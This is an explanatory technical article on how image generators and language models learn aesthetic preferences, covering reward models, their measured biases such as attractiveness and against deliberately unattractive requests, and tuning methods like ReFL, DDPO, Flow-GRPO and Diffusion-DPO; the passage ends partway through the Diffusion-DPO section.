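# Learning aesthetic preferences in image generators and in language models

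## How do image generators and language models learn what people like?

Image generators turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture, and language models turn one into text. Developers build both in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the program learns to imitate a huge collection of existing pictures or writing. Some of that collection is bad, and much of it looks nothing like an answer to a request, so a program that only imitates it can produce good responses but doesn't do so reliably. In the second stage, preference learning, people judge which of two or more outputs is better, and developers train the program on those judgments to make its outputs more like the ones people picked.

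Language models had this second stage before image generators did. Its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and image researchers adopted it almost unchanged. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) modelled their scoring network on the ones for language, and in *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) adapted the training formula of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022. The general method is therefore unlikely to explain any difference between how pictures and prose turn out.

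### The shared procedure

The developer samples several outputs for the same prompt, and people compare them. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score an output for a given prompt, with higher scores for the sort of output people tend to pick. The developer then tunes the generator to produce higher-scoring outputs while keeping it close to the original model. Developers use comparisons because they are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

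OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then tuned the language model on another 31,000, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Xu and colleagues worked on a similar scale. Their annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which produced 136,892 pairs because a single ranking of nine images contains 36 comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues built a web application to collect preferences from its users instead of hired annotators. Users wrote their own prompts, saw two images and chose one. A new image then replaced the one they rejected.

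Preference learning is now one of several training stages for language models. The 2026 recipes that Lambert describes add long runs of training on problems with checkable answers, and some end by merging several specialist models into one. The preference stage still has the most influence on style.

### From choices to scores

People supply choices, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability that one output wins:

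P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model learns its scores from people's recorded choices between pairs of outputs. For each pair, the training penalty is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the model's score for an output. The penalty is small when the model already scores the chosen output well above the rejected one. If A scores one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Over many thousands of pairs, training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as the network can make them.

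### Writing by tokens, painting from noise

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, and adds it to the text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a text with a probability of 0.01. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes, so calculating the probability of the text only requires multiplying them.

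Most current image generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. To train a diffusion model, developers add varying amounts of random noise to real pictures and train a network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and, guided by the prompt, removes part of the noise it estimates at each step. Coarse shapes appear first and details later. A flow model instead learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which each partly formed picture should move on its way from noise to a finished picture. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two approaches describe the same underlying process.

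The probability of a finished picture is hard to compute in a diffusion model. Many different paths through the noise could have ended at the same image, and an exact answer has to account for all of them. Xu and colleagues write that diffusion models offer no likelihoods. Lai and colleagues say more precisely that the likelihood exists but takes too much computation to calculate repeatedly throughout training.

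This matters because the standard way to tune a language model is to sample some answers, score them, and raise the probability of those that scored well. Image researchers can still do something similar one step at a time, because each denoising step, with a little added randomness, has a probability that is easy to compute. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a common version, in which the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, the reward model scores the finished images, and training makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely and the other steps less likely.

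Image generators can also learn from a reward model more directly than language models can. An image is a grid of continuous numbers, so developers can calculate how a slight change to any of them would affect the reward model's score. They can pass this information, called the gradient, back through the denoising steps and adjust the generator in the direction that raises the score. Text is made of discrete tokens, and a word like "grey" can't be changed slightly, so the gradient can't pass back through the choice of a token. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, developers therefore use reinforcement learning, which needs only the score, not its gradient.

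Xu and colleagues built their tuning method on this shortcut. They found that in a 40-step process, the reward model's scores separated promising pictures from poor ones only after about step 30. They therefore passed the gradient back through one randomly chosen step between 30 and 40, since using the last step alone made training very unstable. Training the generator this directly also made it overfit quickly, so they kept mixing in some of the original pretraining task.

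The division between image generators and language models is not exact, because some image generators, such as CogView 2, build a picture out of tokens much as a language model builds a sentence. These generators share the advantages and disadvantages of language models.

### The training objective

With a reward model in hand, the developer tunes the generator to make this quantity as large as possible:

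expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The first term is the average score of the generator's outputs. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the tuned model has drifted from the original. It is the average, over the tuned model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the tuned model than under the original. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of objective for a flow model and sums the penalty over the denoising steps.

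The penalty is meant to limit over-optimization and preserve variety. A reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it learned from. Over-optimization occurs when a generator strays far enough from these to find outputs that score highly but that nobody likes. How much variety remains depends on β. In the optimal solution, an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β).

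Suppose two outputs were equally likely at the start and have scores of 2 and 1, as before. When β is 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, a split of 73% to 27%, which is exactly how often people preferred each. When β is 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the model almost never produces the other output, even though 27% of judgments favored it and nobody called it bad.

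Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Tuning makes an output more likely by an amount that depends on its score, so the score can be calculated from the change in likelihood: r equals β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that is the same for every output to a given prompt. The constant cancels when two outputs are compared. DPO can therefore put the log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the generator directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, without sampling new outputs during training. The ratio is easy to compute for a language model, but *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) calls it "intractable" for a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO uses a substitute. It adds noise to both pictures and checks whether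 the tuned model has improved on the starting model's noise estimates more for the winner than for the loser.

### Three meanings of "better"

A person may prefer an output for different reasons, and these methods don't establish which one applies. The output may be free of defects: the hand has five fingers, the picture contains the three dogs in the prompt, the paragraph does not contradict itself. The choice may also follow population preference, which is what raters prefer on average. Or it may express personal taste, the stable ways in which one person's preferences differ from the population's. A user who reports that a generator "got better" could mean any of these, and a rise in a reward model's score could come from either of the first two.

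Xu and colleagues list distorted bodies and ignored prompt details separately from aesthetics, which they define as closeness to "average or mainstream human preference". That definition excludes personal taste, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry score cannot represent either. If half the raters always choose a muted picture and half always choose a saturated one, the two pictures get equal scores, just as they would if every rater had chosen at random. A personalized reward model can distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones because it also takes in information about the person judging. The commercial image generator Midjourney has a similar personalization feature, which *Midjourney Personalization Flaws* describes as crude but still worth using.

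### Agreement, accuracy and Elo points

Rater agreement is how often different people pick the same output from a pair. Pairwise accuracy is how often a model picks the output that the person picked, and guessing gives 50%. In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, and the reward model's accuracy was 65.1%.

A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree with each other, so a model that only matches that rate may still have room to improve. If 80% of people prefer the same output in every pair, two people drawn at random will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts the majority's choice will be right 80% of the time. To do better than 80%, it would need information about who is judging, and even then some of the remaining errors would probably come from raters' inattention or whim.

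Missing information can also lower agreement. Users of Kirstain and colleagues' application knew what they had hoped to see when they wrote the prompt. Outside annotators, who did not know this, matched the users' choices with 68.0% accuracy. That is only 11.2 percentage points better than random guessing, which would score 56.8% because the scoring gave half a point when only one side called a tie.

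To rank whole models, researchers often use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A gap in points predicts a win rate:

win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Elo_A − Elo_B) / 400))

A model that leads by 100 Elo points wins 64% of comparisons, one that leads by 200 wins 76%, and one that leads by 400 wins 91%. These percentages come from the Bradley-Terry formula, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

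### The puzzle

Many users think pictures have become pleasing faster than prose, even though both media use the same procedure. In *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert asks why models can make beautiful images out of random noise but cannot reliably turn a couple of bullet points into a few good sentences. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, Sun (2026) reports OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's guess that even GPT-7 might manage only the equivalent of "a real poet's okay poem".

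Not everyone accepts the premise. Sun adds that the economist Tyler Cowen is more hopeful than Altman about machine poetry, though not about machine visuals. Res Obscura's *What is happening to writing?* finds that recent Anthropic models write quite well. *Mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, criticizes sameness in both media, citing "ChatGPTese" in text and "the Midjourney look" in images. These are all impressions, not measurements of the gap.

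Those who do see a gap can explain it in at least three ways. Pictures are quicker to judge because a user can glance over a dozen and keep one, while a dozen drafts of a story take an evening to read. People may also agree more about pictures than about writing, which would give image reward models a more consistent signal to learn from. Finally, preference training may narrow the range of text more than the range of images. Language models would then be more prone to mode collapse, in which a model mostly produces a few kinds of output when many would be acceptable, and they would seldom produce the prose that a particular reader would like.

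## What do aesthetic predictors and image reward models measure?

A generator tuned on a score can learn only what the score measures. The first widely used scorer, an aesthetic predictor from 2022, estimated how much people would like a picture without taking the prompt as input. The reward models that followed estimate which of two pictures a person would choose for a given prompt. They predict people's choices better than the earlier predictor, but audits have found that they still give higher scores to a narrow kind of beauty, sometimes even when the user explicitly asked for something else.

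### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

LAION is a non-profit that compiles open datasets of images and captions from the web. Its founder wanted to find the attractive images among more than five billion, too many for people to look through. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a small model for this task that predicts how much people would say they like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10.

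The predictor works on CLIP embeddings instead of pixels. CLIP is an OpenAI model with two parts, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two parts together on pictures and their captions, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. For example, the embedding of a photo of a dog on a beach is close to that of the words "a dog on a beach" and far from that of "a bowl of soup". The image embedding therefore has to carry information about subject, medium and style, some of which also helps predict whether people will like the picture.

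The first version of the predictor was a linear model, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Schuhmann fitted the weights to ratings of 5,000 AI-generated images. For the second version, he added more ratings of generated images, a set of rated logos and about 250,000 photographs from AVA, a research dataset built from an online photography contest. Some larger networks predicted the ratings with slightly less error, but he kept a linear model because its rankings looked best to him.

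In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced where the second version's ratings came from. The contest photographs make up about 60% of the images and have roughly 210 votes each. Another 34% are generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active gave 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the logos. Most images other than the contest photographs have a single rating.

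The contest votes also measure something different from the other ratings. Voters judged each photograph as an entry in a themed contest, and entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, so a 6 for fear may not mean the same thing as a 6 for skyscapes. Schuhmann trained on the average vote, which hides disagreement. The AVA paper had found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional.

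### Scoring an image against its prompt

An aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt when it scores an image, so a beautiful sunset scores well even if the user asked for a wiring diagram. An image reward model scores how well an image suits the prompt, so its training data comes from people comparing images made for the same prompt rather than rating unrelated images one by one.

ImageReward, the reward model of Xu and colleagues, starts from BLIP, another model trained on images and captions. It combines image and text features before a small network turns them into a score, whereas CLIP encodes the image and text separately. Its annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking the set. On 6,399 test comparisons, ImageReward reached a pairwise accuracy of 65.1%, against 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor and 54.8% for unmodified CLIP.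 Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy by only two percentage points.

A scorer that is wrong on a third of image pairs can still be useful for comparing generators, because many of its errors cancel out when its scores are averaged. Xu and colleagues averaged ImageReward's scores over 1,000 images per generator, and the averages ranked six generators in the same order as human judges did.

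Kirstain and colleagues built their reward model, PickScore, on CLIP's structure. The score is the inner product of the prompt's embedding and the image's embedding, multiplied by a constant, and training moves the images that users chose closer to their prompts. For ties, the training target is a 50% chance for each image. They trained the model on 583,747 judgments by 4,375 users, which took less than an hour on eight processors. Its accuracy on held-out choices was 70.5%, higher than that of the outside annotators. The aesthetic predictor scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing on this test. But a model that takes in the prompt may still give it little weight. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often picked a prettier image than CLIP did, and that this image was sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

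Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned CLIP in much the same way on a larger and more varied collection of 798,090 choices among real photographs and images from nine generators. The first version of their score had used about 25,000 choices by Discord users. For the second version, they also had ChatGPT rewrite the user-written prompts, which were full of stock style words. About 15% named the artist Greg Rutkowski. The rewriting made the prompts easier to understand, but it often deleted the style the user had requested. For example, a request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting became one for a regal picture of Isis. When the prompt no longer specifies a style, annotators can judge style only by its general appeal.

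The HPSv2 model reached 83.3% accuracy on its own test set but only 65.7% on ImageReward's. Much of the difference arises because HPSv2's test images come from generators of very different strength, so the better picture in a pair is often obvious, while ImageReward's all come from versions of Stable Diffusion. Even the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, rises from 57.4% on ImageReward's test set to 76.8% on HPSv2's. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the image pairs.

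### HPSv3 and scores as distributions

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected 1.17 million comparisons covering 1.08 million images, including output from newer generators and high-quality photographs. They replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a seven-billion-parameter language model that also takes in images. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair the team had annotated, and they trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among the annotators. The dataset also includes choices Midjourney users made among their own images.

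Earlier reward models give each image a single number. HPSv3 gives it a bell curve, with a mean μ for the estimated score and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty. The chance that A beats B is then the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both curves:

P(A preferred to B) = average of sigmoid(r_A − r_B), with r_A drawn from N(μ_A, σ_A) and r_B from N(μ_B, σ_B)

If A's mean is one point above B's and both scores are certain, A wins 73% of the time, as in the ordinary formula. If both scores have a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 62%. During training, the model can increase the standard deviations for pairs whose labels look unreliable instead of pushing their means far apart.

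Predicting a distribution instead of a single score accounts for little of HPSv3's improvement. On the HPDv3 test set, accuracy was 76.9% with distributions and 76.3% with single scores. A CLIP version trained on the same data reached 63.5%, so the larger vision-language model contributed much more. HPSv3 also doesn't model personal taste, even though it predicts σ, the width of the distribution. A wide distribution could mean that people disagree about a picture or that the training data included few pictures like it, and either way it doesn't show who would like the picture. Ma and colleagues also left out the annotated pairs that people disagreed on, so the model had little chance to learn where people disagree.

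### New designs in 2026

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) turn an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, into a reward model. They add a little noise to a finished picture so that it resembles the generator's training inputs, then pass it through the generator with the prompt. A small network computes a score from the activity in four of the generator's 38 layers. Trained on the same mixture of data as HPSv3, which is built on a vision-language model, DiT-Reward reached 77.6% on HPDv3, slightly above HPSv3. Learning to make pictures seems to produce features about as useful for predicting preferences as those a vision-language model learns.

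For *HPSv3++* (2026), annotators compared images once for how well they followed the text and once for aesthetic quality, two questions that earlier datasets had mixed. Every image came from the same recent generator, Qwen-Image. The HPSv3++ reward model matched 88.1% of the held-out judgments about text and 79.1% of those about aesthetics. "Aesthetic quality" includes plausible anatomy and freedom from visible AI artefacts as well as color and composition, so the 79.1% only partly reflects agreement about taste. Both figures are probably too high, because the test pairs come from a filtered set. The developers dropped a human label whenever two automatic judges, one of them HPSv3, both disagreed with it, which removed about 31% of the original pairs.

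The new model also adjusts its scores for the strength of the generator, which it infers from the image, and for how far tuning has progressed. A second round of training that added these adjustments raised accuracy on HPDv3 from 76.5% to 86.7%. Some of this gain may come from recognizing the stronger generator, since HPDv3 often compares images from different generators. But accuracy also rose on pairs from a single generator, by 4 points for aesthetics and 8 for text, so this can't explain the whole gain.

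Other designs drop the independent score. *PosterReward* (2026), a paper on graphic design, describes reward models that take both images at once and rank them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) replaces the implicit preference with explicit criteria.

The table shows the pairwise accuracy, in percent, that Ma and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and *HPSv3++* report on four test sets. Guessing scores 50%, except on Pick-a-Pic, where it scores 56.8%.

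| Scorer | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not tuned on preferences | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 or 65.1 | 66.8 |
| DiT-Reward | 77.6 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
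| HPSv3++ | 86.7 | not reported | 70.5 | 66.0 |

Ma and colleagues reported that HPSv3 scored 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, but Yang and colleagues got 65.1% when they ran the released model under the test's official rules. Scores on ImageReward's test have risen by about two points over three years as models and datasets have grown. On HPDv3, which has newer images, ImageReward does slightly worse than the aesthetic predictor it was built to replace.

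### How much of the score depends on the prompt?

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, split a reward model's score into two parts:

score(image, prompt) = average score of the image over many prompts + remainder for this prompt

An image's average score across prompts measures its general appeal, and the difference between that average and its score for a particular prompt measures how well it suits that prompt. When two images share a prompt, a reward model can use either general appeal or fit to the prompt to predict which one people prefer. If the image that follows the prompt more faithfully is usually also sharper and more polished, the model can do well in training while learning very little about the prompt.

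Su and colleagues tested how well reward models judge whether a caption matches an image. They kept the image fixed and gave the model a correct and an incorrect caption, so the image's general appeal could not affect the result. The older models could tell which objects were present. ImageReward, for example, rejected 96% of captions that added something invented. On one test of spatial relations, however, the older models scored close to chance, with ImageReward at 52%, PickScore at 51% and HPSv2 at 50%. HPSv3 reached 86% on that test, but the vision-language model that Su and colleagues used as its starting point had scored 97% before any preference training.

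In that last comparison, Su and colleagues took the starting point to be Qwen2.5-VL, but Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL, so some of the difference may come from the model version. The general finding doesn't depend on this comparison, because Su and colleagues saw the same loss when they trained a smaller model on ImageReward's data.

To fix this, they mixed reversed pairs into the training data, each with one image and two captions. For example, an image of a black mug with red liquid has one correct caption and one that swaps the colors. When these pairs made up 24% of the data, their model scored 66.3% on ImageReward's test, about as good as the best earlier scorers, and kept far more of its ability to check a picture against its caption.

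### Which art does the aesthetic predictor favor?

Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor on images of artworks, 249,351 from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. They looked mainly at scores of 6.5 or more, a common cutoff for "high-quality" images.

In WikiArt, cityscapes, portraits and landscapes had the highest median scores, between 5.87 and 5.97. These genres make up 39% of the images but 73% of those that scored 6.5 or more. Abstract paintings had a median of 4.94, and none of the 4,968 reached 6. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, but to one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí.

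Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. Most were oil paintings, watercolors or Japanese woodblock prints, and none came from the African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a preference for Western and Japanese art. The medium may explain part of the difference, since many objects in the low-scoring collections are three-dimensional and the predictor also gave low scores to European sculpture.

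The cutoff is also very strict. LAION released roughly 1.2 billion web images with scores of 4.5 or more, and only about 625,000 of them reached 6.5. In that smaller set, captions that mention women are overrepresented, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people are underrepresented. But captions are an imperfect guide to what a picture shows, because they often leave out traits that the writer takes for granted.

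### Attractive faces

Reward models learn from people's choices, which can depend on who is in the picture. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 participants ranked sets of four faces. They were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some ranked by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and everyone also rated how attractive each face was.

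Participants tended to rank the real photograph whose face they found more attractive above the other real photograph in the set. Differences in generation quality can't explain this, since both photographs were real. The tendency appeared under both instructions but was stronger when participants ranked by aesthetic preference.

Mannering and colleagues then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard. When they matched less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones, the generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points. The attractiveness gap was 34 points on a 100-point scale in the first simulation and 10 in the second, so the two leads aren't directly comparable.

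To test the reward models, the researchers took 100 photographs and edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, which gave 16,000 images. Of these attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). The correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward and disappeared when the captions described each face in detail. The aesthetic predictor and plain CLIP did not show the pattern, so the pattern probably comes from training on people's choices.

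ImageReward's annotators had instructions about fidelity and matching the prompt, while Kirstain and colleagues asked users which image they personally preferred. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) links ImageReward's greater emphasis on matching the prompt to these instructions. The explanation is plausible, and the effect of wording in the face study supports it, but the models differ in many other ways.

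The bias can override an explicit prompt. Mannering and colleagues prompted three generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise in 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. For PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by a separate model. HPSv2.1 gave higher scores to faces that contradicted the prompt, even though it received the prompt along with the images.

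Adding a multiple of the estimated attractiveness to each score removes much of the effect. The researchers choose the multiple to make the corrected scores and attractiveness nearly unrelated while changing the scores as little as possible. For HPSv3's scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, this reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction works only for a bias that someone has already identified and can measure.

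### Asking for an unattractive picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training for a universal standard of beauty overrides users who deliberately want blur, clashing colors or gloom. They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model add two to four features that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting, to each. Generators then made one image from the original caption and one from the altered caption. Guo and colleagues gave reward models the altered caption and checked which image scored higher.

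BLIP, which had no preference training, picked the better match 96.5% of the time, and CLIP 91.3%. PickScore reached 85.1%, ImageReward 76.2%, HPSv2.1 56.5% and HPSv3 38.1%, which is worse than guessing. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and human raters largely agreed with it. The unattractive image was the correct answer in at least nine out of ten pairs, so a scorer that always favored unattractive images would also have done well. On a measure that accounts for this imbalance, BLIP scored 0.888 and HPSv3 scored 0.385, still below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

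Guo and colleagues ran a cleaner test with emotions. They edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as they could. When the prompt asked for the edited emotion, HPSv3 scored the edited picture higher than the original only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so between 79% and 96% of the time.

The pattern held for real pictures. For 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure, the researchers generated a clean image of the same content. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the effect in the photograph. Under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, a 5.9-point lead means a predicted win rate above 99%. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, lower than most modern generators on HPSv3's leaderboard. BLIP matched the paintings to their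 captions almost perfectly, so their content was not too obscure for a model to recognize.

Guo and colleagues consider the objections that these features are technical flaws and that a default ought to please most people. They answer that, of the dimensions they varied, only lack of clarity might count as a flaw, and even blur can convey motion or mood. They accept a popular default as long as an explicit request can override it, and they point out that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image already produce both conventional and deliberately unattractive pictures well. The evidence supports this narrower position better than a case against aesthetic training in general. A reward model is meant to predict population preference, so it can reasonably prefer polished pictures when the prompt doesn't specify a style. But it is also meant to judge which image suits the prompt, and it fails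 to do so if it marks down a grainy picture when the prompt asks for grain.

### Is a crude score good enough for filtering?

The aesthetic predictor was made to sort billions of web images. A score that judges art poorly can still do this well, because a filter only has to improve the collection on average and can get many individual images wrong. There is some evidence that the predictor's average scores are informative. When Ma and colleagues ranked 11 generators by average score, the predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the human ranking, almost the same as ImageReward's 0.77, even though the predictor doesn't take prompts as input. Stable Diffusion V1 was trained on LAION images with predicted scores of 5 or more, about a quarter of those with English captions.

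But a filter's mistakes affect some kinds of image more than others. More than half of WikiArt's abstract paintings score below 5, while most of its landscapes score well above 5, so a cutoff of 5 would remove far more of the abstract paintings. When Ma and colleagues used the predictor to choose photographs for HPSv3's training data, they reduced this problem by keeping the top 10% within each category, because some subjects, such as products, get low scores across the board. Even so, the 57,759 photographs that represent the best of real photography in HPSv3's data are ones that the older predictor scored highly for their category.

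Stable Diffusion's success can't show that the filter helped, because we don't know how the same model would have turned out with a random quarter of the images. To find out, developers would have to train the same generator on three equally large sets of images: a random sample, the top scorers overall, and the top scorers within each subject and medium. People would then compare the results on ordinary users' prompts and, separately, on prompts for abstract, non-Western and deliberately unattractive pictures. Researchers also use the predictor to evaluate generators, but it couldn't be the judge here because it would favor a generator trained on images it scored highly. The defence would hold if filtering improved the ordinary pictures without making the others worse. If filtering within categories brought the same improvement with less damage, there would be no good reason to use a single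 cutoff.

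## What does tuning an image generator on these scores gain, and where does it fail?

Unlike a filter, which scores existing pictures once, tuning repeatedly scores new pictures from the generator and moves the generator towards whatever scored well, so small mistakes in the score can add up. In the best human comparisons so far, people choose the tuned model's images over the original's about 60% of the time. But tuning for too long, or on a preference score alone, can make the images worse while the score keeps rising.

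The main tuning methods differ in what they need from a reward model. ReFL needs the reward model's gradient, while DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT need only its score for each finished image. Diffusion-DPO does not use a separate reward model.

### ReFL: sending the reward back through one late step

Xu and colleagues call their method reward feedback learning, or ReFL. For each prompt, ReFL starts from noise and runs most of the denoising steps without storing the information needed to compute gradients. It then takes one more step with that information stored and estimates the finished picture directly. The reward model scores the estimate, and the gradient of the score passes back through that step to the generator's weights.

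Xu and colleagues pick that step at random from the last ten of 40, because earlier estimates are too rough to judge and training on the final step alone was unstable. They don't explain the instability, but the final step removes only the last traces of noise, which probably leaves little to improve except surface texture.

ReFL needs a reward model that supplies a gradient, which rules out rewards such as a person's vote or a yes-or-no answer from another program. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, add that high memory use and unstable gradients restrict methods of this kind to the low-noise steps, when the composition is mostly settled.

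Human annotators ranked images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and several tuned versions of it on 466 prompts from real users. They ranked images from the version tuned with ReFL above the original model's 58.8% of the time, and 58.5% of the time on 90 deliberately difficult prompts.

### DDPO: denoising as a chain of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a gradient from the reward model. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each denoising step as a decision. The situation is the prompt and the current noisy picture, the decision is the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the reward arrives only at the end. Training changes the generator's weights in this direction:

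average over samples of: r(finished picture) × sum over steps of ∇ log p(next picture | current picture, prompt)

Here ∇ log p is the change in weights that would make a given step more likely. At each step, the network predicts the next picture and the sampler adds a little random noise to it. If the finished picture scores well, training shifts each prediction towards the noisy picture that the sampler produced at that step. The reward model can be a black box, since the formula uses only its score.

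Black and colleagues used image file size as a reward and found that the generator followed it literally. It removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left when rewarded for small files, and added fine noise and sharp edges when rewarded for large ones. When they used scores from the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor as the reward, with prompts naming common animals, the generator's output changed from natural-looking pictures to artistic drawings. The prompts didn't ask for drawings, but the highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks.

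These experiments compare rewards and sample pictures rather than human ratings, so they show that DDPO can raise a score, but not that people like the results better. The published curve for the aesthetic reward also warrants caution, because *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports that the original code for that reward had a bug. That paper instead uses figures obtained directly from DDPO's developers.

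### Flow-GRPO: comparing pictures within a group

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach to flow models. A flow model normally turns the same starting noise into the same picture every time. Reinforcement learning needs different pictures to compare, so Flow-GRPO adds noise at each step and corrects the velocity so that, in theory, the distribution of partly formed pictures at every step stays the same.

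The generator then makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and each picture's score counts only relative to the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four pictures score 5, 6, 7 and 10, the average is 7 and the advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the steps that produced the last picture more likely and those that produced the first two less likely. Liu and colleagues used rougher pictures for training, made in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which sped up training more than fourfold without lowering the final reward.

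The clearest gains came on tasks with checkable answers. On GenEval, a test that uses object detection to check counts, colors and positions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63% to 95%. Its accuracy at writing requested text rose from 59% to 92%. These runs used the KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model close to the original. Without the penalty, the generator still reached 95% on GenEval, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 when the penalty was used.

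Tuning on PickScore without the penalty made the pictures less varied and they converged on a single style, but the quality scores did not fall. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the quality scores overlap with PickScore. Their main results rest on automatic scores like these, so it is unclear how much of the gain on PickScore people would notice.

### Diffusion-DPO: learning from stored choices

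Diffusion-DPO trains directly on pairs of pictures that people have already compared. *ToPO* (2026), which repeats the method as a baseline, uses 851,293 pairs from the second version of Kirstain and colleagues' Pick-a-Pic dataset, with ties removed. Lai and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning instead needs new samples for every update and often several large models in memory.

The training penalty depends on how tuning changes the model's errors in estimating the noise added to the two pictures. Suppose the original model's error is 0.30 on both. If tuning lowers the error to 0.28 on the winner and raises it to 0.31 on the loser, the margin is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 in the winner's favor, and the penalty falls.

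But the penalty also falls if the errors rise to 0.31 on the winner and 0.35 on the loser. The margin is then 0.04, even though the model has become worse at both pictures.

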